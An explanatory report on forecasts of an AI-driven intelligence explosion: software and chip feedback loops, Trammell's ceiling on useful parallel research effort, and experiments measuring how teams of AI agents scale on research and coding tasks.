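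They think it could go another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond that. For example, the brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far less than developers would use for a language model of that size. Most of what a person learns is irrelevant to AI research, and evolution had to build the brain out of slow parts. Adding the two ranges gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute, which combines growth in actual compute with savings from better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

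In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software is a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values for each input. The table shows how often the runs produced a given amount of progress in a short period.

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
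|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, half of which is attributed to software and half to compute. Three years of overall progress from software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the results for a full year. If software progress stayed at its initial faster pace, three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumed range for the initial speed-up, the chances of these are about 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the table. Acceleration in some runs and slowing in others seem to roughly cancel out. The loop matters more over four months. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in that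 time would be about 20% rather than 40%, and ten years would be impossible.

Aschenbrenner forecast a decade of software progress in a year, which is equivalent to about five years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply a 20% to 60% chance of that. Aschenbrenner put the jump at five orders of magnitude or more, and an estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%.

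### From 30,000 researchers to 30 million

Davidson and Houlden illustrate what six years of progress might mean with a company that goes from 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent AIs thinking at 120 times human speed.

The starting figure of 30,000 AIs working at 30 times human speed comes from applying their definition of full automation to a company with 1,000 researchers. These AIs would do the work of 900,000 people, which they checked against what the hardware could support. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, a company that trained its model with 10^21 FLOP per second could use the same chips to run about a million human-equivalents.

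The later figures are based on a guess by Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He supposed that a developer could turn each tenfold increase in effective compute into three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and much more capable. Six such increases give about 730 times as many copies at 3.8 times the speed, which he rounds to 1,000 and 4.

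Greenblatt measured ability by rank within a profession. Each step improves an AI's rank about 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 50th. According to Davidson and Houlden, six steps would put the AI about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a median one.

Some evidence supports the gain in ability. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams written for people, and Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. He offers no comparable evidence for the number of copies or their speed, and calls the whole exercise more speculative than his usual work.

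The illustration also assumes six years of progress, twice as much as Davidson and Houlden think will probably fit into one year. With three years of progress, Greenblatt's conversion gives about 800,000 copies running at nearly 60 times human speed. They would still do as much work as almost 50 million people, but they would exceed human ability by much less than in the illustration.

### Chips and chip factories

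AIs could improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two feedback loops to the software one. In the chip technology loop, AIs take over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AIs and robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

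| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and print chips | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | about 80% | about 5 |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, a much better return than most estimates for software. Chip production hardly needs new ideas, since twice as many robots can build twice as many factories as long as the raw materials last.

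The software feedback loop will probably start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. The loops would then add to one another. With all three running, Forethought estimates about a 90% chance that progress would eventually accelerate, assuming that regulation or conflict doesn't prevent it. So if software progress stalled, an intelligence explosion might only be delayed until robots could build chip factories.

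Each loop would also put different companies or countries in control. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely a company in the United States. Better chips would require cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Building factories rapidly would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

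### The weakest assumptions

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They are least sure about the limits of software, which they estimate by multiplying several guesses about how far learning could improve on the brain. The resulting gains in training efficiency are much bigger than any on record. The largest recorded gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years.

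They also assume that progress follows smooth trends and that nobody stops the process to study a new model, check that it is safe, or deal with legal risks. A new approach to AI could make progress much faster than they forecast, and progress could be much slower if current methods stopped working soon after AIs took over the research.

The equation Eth and Davidson use implies that every doubling of the total research ever done produces a fixed number of doublings in software quality. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar rule for decades, but the evidence for AI is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson say that an error in the equation's form could overturn their analysis.

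Davidson and Houlden worry less about the time it takes to train new models. If software made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to cut a two-month training run to a third of its length, and the rest to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their own model in which training has to get twice as fast whenever progress does, and the probabilities barely changed. They got similar results when they let AI take over the research gradually.

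The penalty of 0.6 is the most important number for parallel computing, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for it. They apply the same penalty to a group of any size. In their model, with compute for experiments fixed, multiplying the number of copies by a thousand always speeds up progress about eightfold, whether the company starts with 30 copies or 30 million. The equation has no parallelisation ceiling (a point beyond which extra researchers have nothing useful to do).

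## The case for slower growth: parallel work runs into limits

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that there is always a limit to how much research effort today's tools can put to use at once, and that AI copies beyond it add nothing. He thinks a model without such a limit cannot reliably forecast an intelligence explosion.

### The ceiling on useful effort

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. Yet the standard equation, with its parallel penalty of 0.6, implies that if 100 engineers could double productivity in a year, about 7 billion could do it in ten minutes.

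An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because the engineers could then test many changes at once. Trammell calls this kind of tool parallelisation technology, meaning anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. He also counts the agent teams developed by Anthropic, which let one project make use of more compute at a time. His proposal is that:

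useful research effort = the smaller of available effort and the parallelisation ceiling

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and its tools can keep 1,000 usefully busy. If the number of researchers grows tenfold a year and the number its tools can support doubles, after one year the company has 10,000 researchers and useful work for 2,000. After three years it has a million researchers and useful work for 8,000. Useful effort has only doubled each year, and more than 99% of the researchers contribute nothing.

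Human research staffs rarely grow that fast, so Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to organise them. Automation could make the shortage of ways to organise researchers the greater constraint. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that, once AIs do all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times as large.

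### Three speeds for the ceiling

What happens after automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than steady growth requires, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may make progress faster, but progress won't keep accelerating.

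The equation from the last section gives a rough idea of how much these cases differ. Suppose again that a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, so r is 1.2, and that software improves tenfold. The same chips can now run ten times as many researchers. But if the ceiling already limits their useful effort, that effort grows only as much as the ceiling does.

| Rise in the ceiling for each tenfold improvement in software | Pace of progress afterwards | Pace after six tenfold improvements |
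|---|---|---|
| Tenfold or more | 1.26 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| Eightfold | 1.10 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 6.8-fold | unchanged | unchanged |
| Twofold | about half as fast | about an eightieth as fast |

With these numbers, a slow explosion is possible if the ceiling rises eightfold, but no explosion is possible if it rises less than sevenfold. If the ceiling only doubles, progress slows down, which is worse than any of Trammell's cases.

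If r is higher, progress can accelerate even when the ceiling rises much more slowly. The ceiling has to rise by a factor of more than 10^(1/r) for each tenfold improvement in software. Davidson and Houlden's range for r went up to 3.6, and at that value a factor of 1.9 would be enough. So someone who believes in a strong feedback loop has much less reason to worry about the ceiling than someone who thinks r is barely above 1.

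Trammell therefore thinks estimates of r are useful but no longer settle the question. If r is below 1, software progress won't explode on a fixed stock of chips, with or without a ceiling. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The historical data can't show this if, as he believes, the ceiling seldom mattered in the past.

### Why research is hard to divide

Trammell shows that a developer could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

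Experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth: each one includes serial work, which only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten.

Suppose, for example, that each experiment takes 30 days and tests one change, and that the value of the changes follows a bell curve. The best of ten changes will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. A team that tests ten changes a month, building on the best one each time, could gain about 18 standard deviations in a year with only 120 experiments, if the gains add up. A team that tests a million changes at once would finish 11 months sooner but gain about a quarter as much.

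The thinking behind the experiments needs coordination too. Researchers have to learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions.

Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising directions and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will cover about 95 directions, a thousand will cover about 632, and ten thousand will cover nearly all of them. Going from one thousand to ten thousand researchers therefore increases the number of directions covered by less than 60%. With good management, the first thousand could cover every direction, but additional researchers would have nothing new to explore until somebody found more.

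Copies of one model may do worse than random choice, because they tend to favour the same ideas. Trammell regards this as a severe limitation of current AI. He writes that the biases of instances of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would be highly correlated even if every instance were as smart as Einstein, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

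Statistics gives a sense of how quickly shared errors make extra copies useless. If n copies each estimate something, and their errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies provide about as much information as nine independent estimates, and a million copies provide as much as ten. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of copies provides no more information than two independent estimates. Shared errors do less harm when an experiment can identify the one right answer among many wrong ones, but if all the copies have the same blind spot, none of them may produce the right answer.

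Combining what different copies have learned is also hard. A reader of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* objected to devrandom's idea of passing one copy's fine-tuning on to all the others, because fine-tuning a model on one task slightly degrades its performance on many others. A developer could pass on a few new skills this way, but probably couldn't merge a million separately trained copies into one model of the same size that had all their skills. The reader, who sometimes couldn't follow their own code the morning after writing it, also doubted that identical copies would always understand each other's work.

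### The ceiling set by human work

These limits would remain even if AIs did all the research. While some tasks still need people, there is another ceiling, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives mathematically. However much compute a company has, its research capacity cannot exceed:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. The formula applies when σ is below 1, which means that no amount of work on the automated tasks can fully replace the rest.

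If σ is zero, every task is indispensable, and the limit is L / (1 − α), the same as in Amdahl's law. A company with 1,000 researchers and AI that can do 90% of the tasks could never achieve more than 10,000 researchers could without AI. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100,000 researchers.

Automating the remaining tasks raises this ceiling much more than adding chips does. With σ at 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling a hundredfold, to the equivalent of 10 million researchers. Full automation removes the human ceiling and leaves only the kind of ceiling that Trammell describes.

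### Naam: more speed, but little more intelligence

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more copies of an AI can solve many problems sooner, but adds much less to intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he draws on, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether.

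Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI research runs into diminishing returns at every step. He tentatively estimated that the software feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He also noted that OpenAI's researchers were using 124 times as many tokens each but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This could mean that extra AI work is hard to use, although a shortage of chips for experiments would have the same effect.

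Naam compares how much adding agents helps in real experiments with how much models of an intelligence explosion assume it helps. He draws the curves up to 100 agents and then extrapolates them to a billion. He scales each curve so that its gain between one agent and ten is one unit, which makes all the curves agree at ten agents and differ only beyond that.

The gain from adding agents depends heavily on which curve relates their number to research speed. One unit here is the speed gained by going from one agent to ten. If research speed rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.6, as in the Forethought models before the adjustment for fixed compute, going from one agent to 100 gains about 5 units and going to a billion gains about 84,000. If each tenfold increase in agents instead adds the same amount of speed, the gains are 2 units and 9 units. If the curve levels off, a billion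 agents might gain hardly more than ten do.

Naam's comparison is good evidence against assuming that large groups of agents will keep getting better at hard problems, but weaker evidence about the speed of AI research. The models predict how fast a field advances, and a field can advance faster by solving more problems of the same difficulty. If an experiment measures the share of problems that agents solve, its curve must also level off below 100%, even if the agents are still improving. The huge gap at a billion agents comes from extending the curves far beyond any experiment.

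Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like, and says the returns may change. His prediction is about today's models. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in how well agents divide problems up. He adds that such an advance may depend on the structure of machine learning problems, because better management of the agents won't help much if the problems can't be divided.

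OpenAI recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. The economist Noah Smith mentions this result, which seems to count against Naam's argument, in his introduction to Naam's essay. But one success doesn't show that a swarm can produce breakthroughs regularly, and finding out how much the number of agents mattered would require a comparison with a smaller group of the same agents. Smith also wonders how important Naam's argument is when individual models keep improving so quickly.

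### How fast the ceiling could rise

Trammell expects replacing human researchers with machines to raise the ceiling a great deal. New AI instances can start with the same context as existing ones, without years of education, and can share code, experiment logs and other results. But he thinks this would be a single large jump, after which the ceiling would again rise only as fast as researchers could improve it.

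Even a single jump could delay the limit for a long time. In Davidson and Houlden's illustration, a company goes from 30,000 AI researchers to 30 million. If its tools could keep a million of them busy, the limit would have no effect until the workforce had grown 33-fold. By then the AIs would also be much more capable than at the start.

Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because developers can change neural networks far more easily than anyone can change a brain. Fine-tuning or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, could give each instance different habits of thought. This would reduce duplication and shared errors. But copies with different weights would lose some of the advantages of being identical, since an update made for one might not work in another.

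Coordination may also improve faster than people expect. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes that AI systems learned to organise group work themselves. He had thought that people would have to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies, and that working out how would take time. Epoch AI's newsletter *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted a change of this kind, in which developers would train models for teamwork instead of relying on the elaborate written instructions that many groups of agents then used.

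In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. They note that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social. This is a reason to take large groups seriously, but cells and cultures had a very long time to develop ways of working together. Trammell asks whether AI teams can develop them as fast as their numbers grow. Research on raising the limit on what parallel work can achieve is itself subject to that limit.

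Progress could also accelerate without more copies. Trammell notes that each instance may become more intelligent and better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Unlike human researchers, AIs presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and some economic models suggest that this alone could greatly speed up technological progress.

Faster thinking would help too. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, AIs that think 30 times as fast as people would make research 5.5 times as fast even if a ceiling made extra copies useless. If there were also 30 times as many of them and the extra copies were useful, research would be 15 times as fast. But the AIs would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, so faster thinking would help more with limits on coordination than with serial depth.

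AI companies show little sign so far of having reached a ceiling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Trammell's model predicts this for a company still below its ceiling, so the finding doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is.

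Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects to forecasts, especially of its timing, that leave out a quantity hardly anyone has studied. The ceiling also matters much less for the chip production loop that Forethought described, because a second identical factory is as useful as the first.

To measure the limits of parallel work, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then see when extra agents start duplicating work or getting in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools move that point. But a large group may also slow down because it has already found the easy improvements. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing 100 agents working for ten days with ten agents working for 100 days. Both groups would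 put in the same total effort, so if the larger one achieved less, the likely cause would be working in parallel.

He has in mind the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Programmers already compete to train it as quickly as possible. METR (2026) used this contest to estimate the returns to human effort, and found that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. It proposes comparing people and AI agents by the budget at which people become the better value. That comparison measures how much progress money buys, but not how many agents can usefully work at once.

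## Evidence on many copies working on one problem

Trammell and Naam expect extra copies of an AI to stop helping at some point. Researchers can test this by adding more and more copies of one trained model without changing its weights. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Most chose tasks that a program can grade, and few ran more than a hundred agents at once.

### Best-of-N

The simplest method is to have each copy attempt the same task separately and keep the highest-scoring attempt. Researchers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts. By 2021 they were training models to pick the best of many answers to mathematics problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, grows with the number of attempts.

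Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, calculate the gain from a single pool of runs. They take every possible group of N runs from the pool and average the groups' best scores. Five runs that scored 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 give these results:

| Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 9.0 |

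Each further attempt adds less than the one before, because it has a higher score to beat.

Best-of-N also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt is best. If a model answers a hard question correctly one time in five, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.8^20, or almost 99%. If the answer is a proof that a computer can check, the user will find a right one. Otherwise, the user has about 16 wrong answers mixed with four right ones. If most of the wrong answers agree, picking the most common answer will fail more often than picking one at random.

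*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* measures how much using many copies of a model improves accuracy without a scorer. On a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, a single attempt by Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, was right 64.3% of the time. Taking a majority vote raised this to 68.7%, with most of the gain coming from the first ten attempts. Copies that read each other's answers and revised their own reached 70.0%, but using more than four copies made the results worse. The best arrangement, which passed the answers through several layers of copies that combined them, reached 71.4%. This was seven percentage points better than a single attempt and used about 20 times the compute.

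Scoring attempts can take more hardware than generating them. To run 100 agents at once on a chip-programming task, Wang and colleagues needed 40 chips for the model and another 100 to test the programs the agents wrote.

### A hundred agents on twelve tasks

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough of these experiments, with more than 8,000 agent runs. They chose 12 long tasks that a program can score, in fields from geophysics to cybersecurity. One task was to find the source of groundwater pollution from measurements at wells, and another was to fill gaps in a large computer-checked mathematical proof. Each agent had 12 hours, or six on the cybersecurity task. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and is far from the strongest available.

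The researchers compared 100 agents working alone, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes at any time, and they had no manager or assigned roles. A team's score was the best result any member achieved, and the scorer then picked the best team.

Adding more agents that worked alone quickly brought diminishing returns. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 made over a single agent, and 50 achieved 81% to 100%. Naam is pessimistic about very large groups because of curves that flatten like this.

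Teams of ten did better on ten of the 12 tasks. The results for six of the tasks show how much the advantage varied:

| Task | Average lone agent | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a proof (% filled) | 3.5 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network (score out of 100) | 52.1 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Finding a pollution source (score, no upper limit) | 49.1 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
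| Speeding up part of a neural network (runs per millisecond) | 7.3 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid (score out of 100) | 62.0 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up text generation (tokens per millisecond) | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Across all 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored on average 27% higher than 100 lone agents. More than half of this gain comes from the proof task, where teams almost tripled the score. Without that task, the average gain would be about 12%. Collaboration seems to help most when an agent rarely makes progress alone but can use what another agent has found. If almost every attempt fails completely, as on the text-generation task, agents have little to share.

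Communication clearly provided a benefit that repeated attempts alone did not. On the task of speeding up part of a neural network, the average team of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents. The forum posts help explain why. Agents mostly used them to report what they had tried and how it scored, with tags such as WIN and FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

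The same copying can make a large team settle on one approach too early. Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100. Splitting the same number of agents into ten separate teams gave scores 8% to 30% higher. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

However, they ran these very large teams only once or twice per task. If size made no difference, a fall on all four tasks would still happen by chance about one time in 16. The forum may also have contributed to the fall, since in the largest teams its index listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent had not read. On the network task, both teams of 50 scored perfectly. The evidence that small teams beat lone agents is much stronger than the evidence that teams get worse beyond a certain size.

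In another version, a manager agent assigned all the work, and the other agents could share findings only through it. On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, these teams did worse than both teams without a manager and lone agents, because the workers kept waiting for the manager.

Giving one agent more time hardly helped either. On the network task, lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours used as much agent time as one working for 12, and averaged 57.4. The better of two agents who worked separately for six hours averaged 57.6, so with two agents the benefit came from having a second attempt. Yudkowsky had expected long serial effort to beat many short efforts in parallel, and this result suggests the opposite. But it comes from one task and a fairly weak model that had stopped producing new ideas, so it is a poor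 test of his claim about generations of research.

Wang and colleagues also compared their teams with GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, teams of the much smaller Qwen model did better on four of eight tasks, which matters for laws based on training compute. GPT-5.6-sol usually scored well, but its results varied little between runs, so running it several times added little.

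Teams helped less with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen. They clearly won on the pollution task and on speeding up part of a neural network, but tied with lone agents on three of the eight tasks. Lone agents were slightly ahead on the proof task, where teams had helped Qwen a lot. With stronger models, teams may therefore be worth using only on harder problems.

### Why extra attempts add less and less

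A short calculation explains most of these results. Suppose the scores of individual attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N attempts should be near the score that only one attempt in N exceeds. Far above the mean, the chance of scoring more than u standard deviations above it falls roughly as e^(−u²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives u²/2 = ln N, so u is √(2 ln N) and:

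expected best ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Now let each attempt be the work of a team of k agents. A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams, so:

expected best ≈ μ_k + σ_k × √(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation for teams of size k. Lone agents (k = 1) benefit most from selection but have a low mean. One big team (k = B) makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from selection, and the second term disappears because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Small teams have a higher mean than lone agents and still make several attempts.

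The network task, Graph Node Classification, shows this with real figures. The square-root formula leaves out some smaller terms and always overestimates for groups of this size, so the table also gives a more exact calculation.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Attempts | Square-root formula | Exact calculation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lone agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 87.9 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
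| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

Selection adds 29.6 points to the lone agents' score and 13.1 to the teams'. The average team scores 26.9 points more than the average lone agent, so the teams still lead by 10.4 points after selection.

The best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Cutting the number of attempts to ten lowers the best result by only about one standard deviation, and even a million attempts, as in the earlier example of testing a million changes at once, would not quite double the 2.5. Someone who already has a hundred copies would gain much more by raising the mean, through a better model, better tools or better teamwork, than by adding copies.

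The calculation is less reliable on other tasks. On nine of the 12 tasks, it correctly predicts whether teams or lone agents do better. On the task of speeding up part of a neural network, it predicts that teams will gain 1%, but they gained 40%. Lone agents' scores on that task cluster just below 12, while the calculation assumes a bell curve, which has no such ceiling.

### Splitting a fixed budget

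In the experiments above, a group with more agents also had more compute. A company that can't get more chips can only add agents by giving each one less compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. They gave a group of agents the same tools, instructions and total compute as a single agent.

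Compared with a single agent, groups of agents performed between 81% better and 70% worse. The largest gain came when one agent coordinated the others on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. Groups whose members communicated directly did 9% better than a single agent at searching the web. Every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Splitting the compute budget left each agent with too little to follow the whole chain of reasoning.

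Groups also tended to do worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task. Beyond that point, coordination hurt performance more than it helped. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that teams help less when the model is stronger.

Kim and colleagues found managers more useful than Wang and colleagues did. Errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately, compared with about four-fold when a central manager checked their work. The findings probably differ because Wang and colleagues' agents could usually find out from a program whether an attempt had worked, so a manager mostly added waiting time. When no program can do this, someone has to check for mistakes, which a manager can do.

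Kim and colleagues' statistical model picks the best way to organise the agents in 87% of the cases held back for testing. But it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is much better at ranking the options than at predicting how well each will do.

### A theory of when many agents beat one

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) work out when splitting a budget among agents should help. In their theory, the agents send reports to a coordinator, which combines them into one answer by averaging or voting. Agents share some errors, messages lose information, and the coordinator can read only a limited amount of text at once.

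The reading limit matters once groups are large. If a coordinator can read 200,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, it can handle 100 agents. A thousand agents need a hierarchy in which coordinators report to other coordinators, and information can be lost at each added layer.

Suppose that giving a single agent x times as much compute divides its error by x^β, and that using N agents divides the error by N^t. Many agents are then the better use of the budget if t is larger than β. If each coordinator averages the reports of b agents whose errors have correlation ρ, the theory gives:

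t = −ln(ρ + (1 − ρ)/b) / ln b

With groups of ten, t is 1 if the errors are independent, 0.72 if their correlation is 0.1, and 0.26 if it is 0.5. So if β is 0.5, splitting the budget helps at a correlation of 0.1 but not at 0.5.

The theory also gives the best amount of work per agent. At a correlation of 0.1, with 2,000-token reports, communication uses about 4,400 tokens per agent, and each agent should use about 10,000 tokens for its own work. Agents that use fewer are too weak to justify the tokens used on communication, and if each agent would use many more, it is better to add agents instead.

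When a hierarchy of agents answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, adding layers helps only if coordinators misread less than a certain share of the messages. If agents work in groups of three, make independent errors and judge only slightly better than a coin toss, a majority vote multiplies their small advantage by 1.5. If a coordinator misreads a share e of the messages, the factor becomes 1.5 × (1 − 2e). The advantage therefore grows with every layer if fewer than one message in six is misread, but if more are misread it shrinks with every layer, until a deep enough hierarchy does little better than chance however many agents it has.

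Liu, Kong and Pei tested these predictions only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions, though they point out that Kim and colleagues found similar bottlenecks in real agents. The theory applies least well to tasks with a reliable scorer, because a coordinator who can check a proof, for example, needs only one agent to be right rather than most of them.

### When agents depend on each other's work

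In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments with larger groups in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

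The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the independent agents were restricted to the core code. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per token. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to look, and independent agents could have been given the same freedom. Only 12 flaws were found in both searches.

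Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together in 12 hours, which required combining all their code into a single program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the program fell steeply as groups grew. At 80 agents, each model opened around 900 proposals and left most unresolved, often because they conflicted.

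Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 kept merging its changes when its agents worked on the same files. Telling the agents to form particular teams or obey a chief executive made little difference. The group size at which coordination broke down therefore seems to depend more on training than on instructions, and it changed within a few model releases. However, merging code is only part of making a game, and all the games the agents made were bad.

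The experiments also show that the copies tend to make similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their working copy of the code. When a group of agents was told to create something impressive and could choose any kind of program, more than half of them built either a compiler or the same kind of graphics program.

Another experiment tested Yudkowsky's claim that many minds with parts of the evidence do not equal one mind with all of it. Anthropic gave four agents partly different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they had in common favoured the wrong choice, while the facts that pointed to the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of most models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, because they relied on the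 facts everyone already knew. Yudkowsky's claim fits these models well. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model, came much closer to the single agent and were right about 85% of the time.

Even when a task divides naturally, splitting it among agents may work less well than having them attempt it separately. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs and prove them correct. One method ran 16 agents working separately for up to 32 turns each. The other split the proof into parts and allowed up to 128 agents eight turns each, a limit twice as high in total. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74% of the problems with separate attempts and 67% with splitting. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also did worse with splitting, but Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better.

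### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Companies have also used agents for much bigger projects. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a processor. As Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler could compile the Linux operating system.

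The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by creating a small text file, so that the others would pick something else. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests that let the agents judge their progress. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was trivial to divide because each agent could fix a different one.

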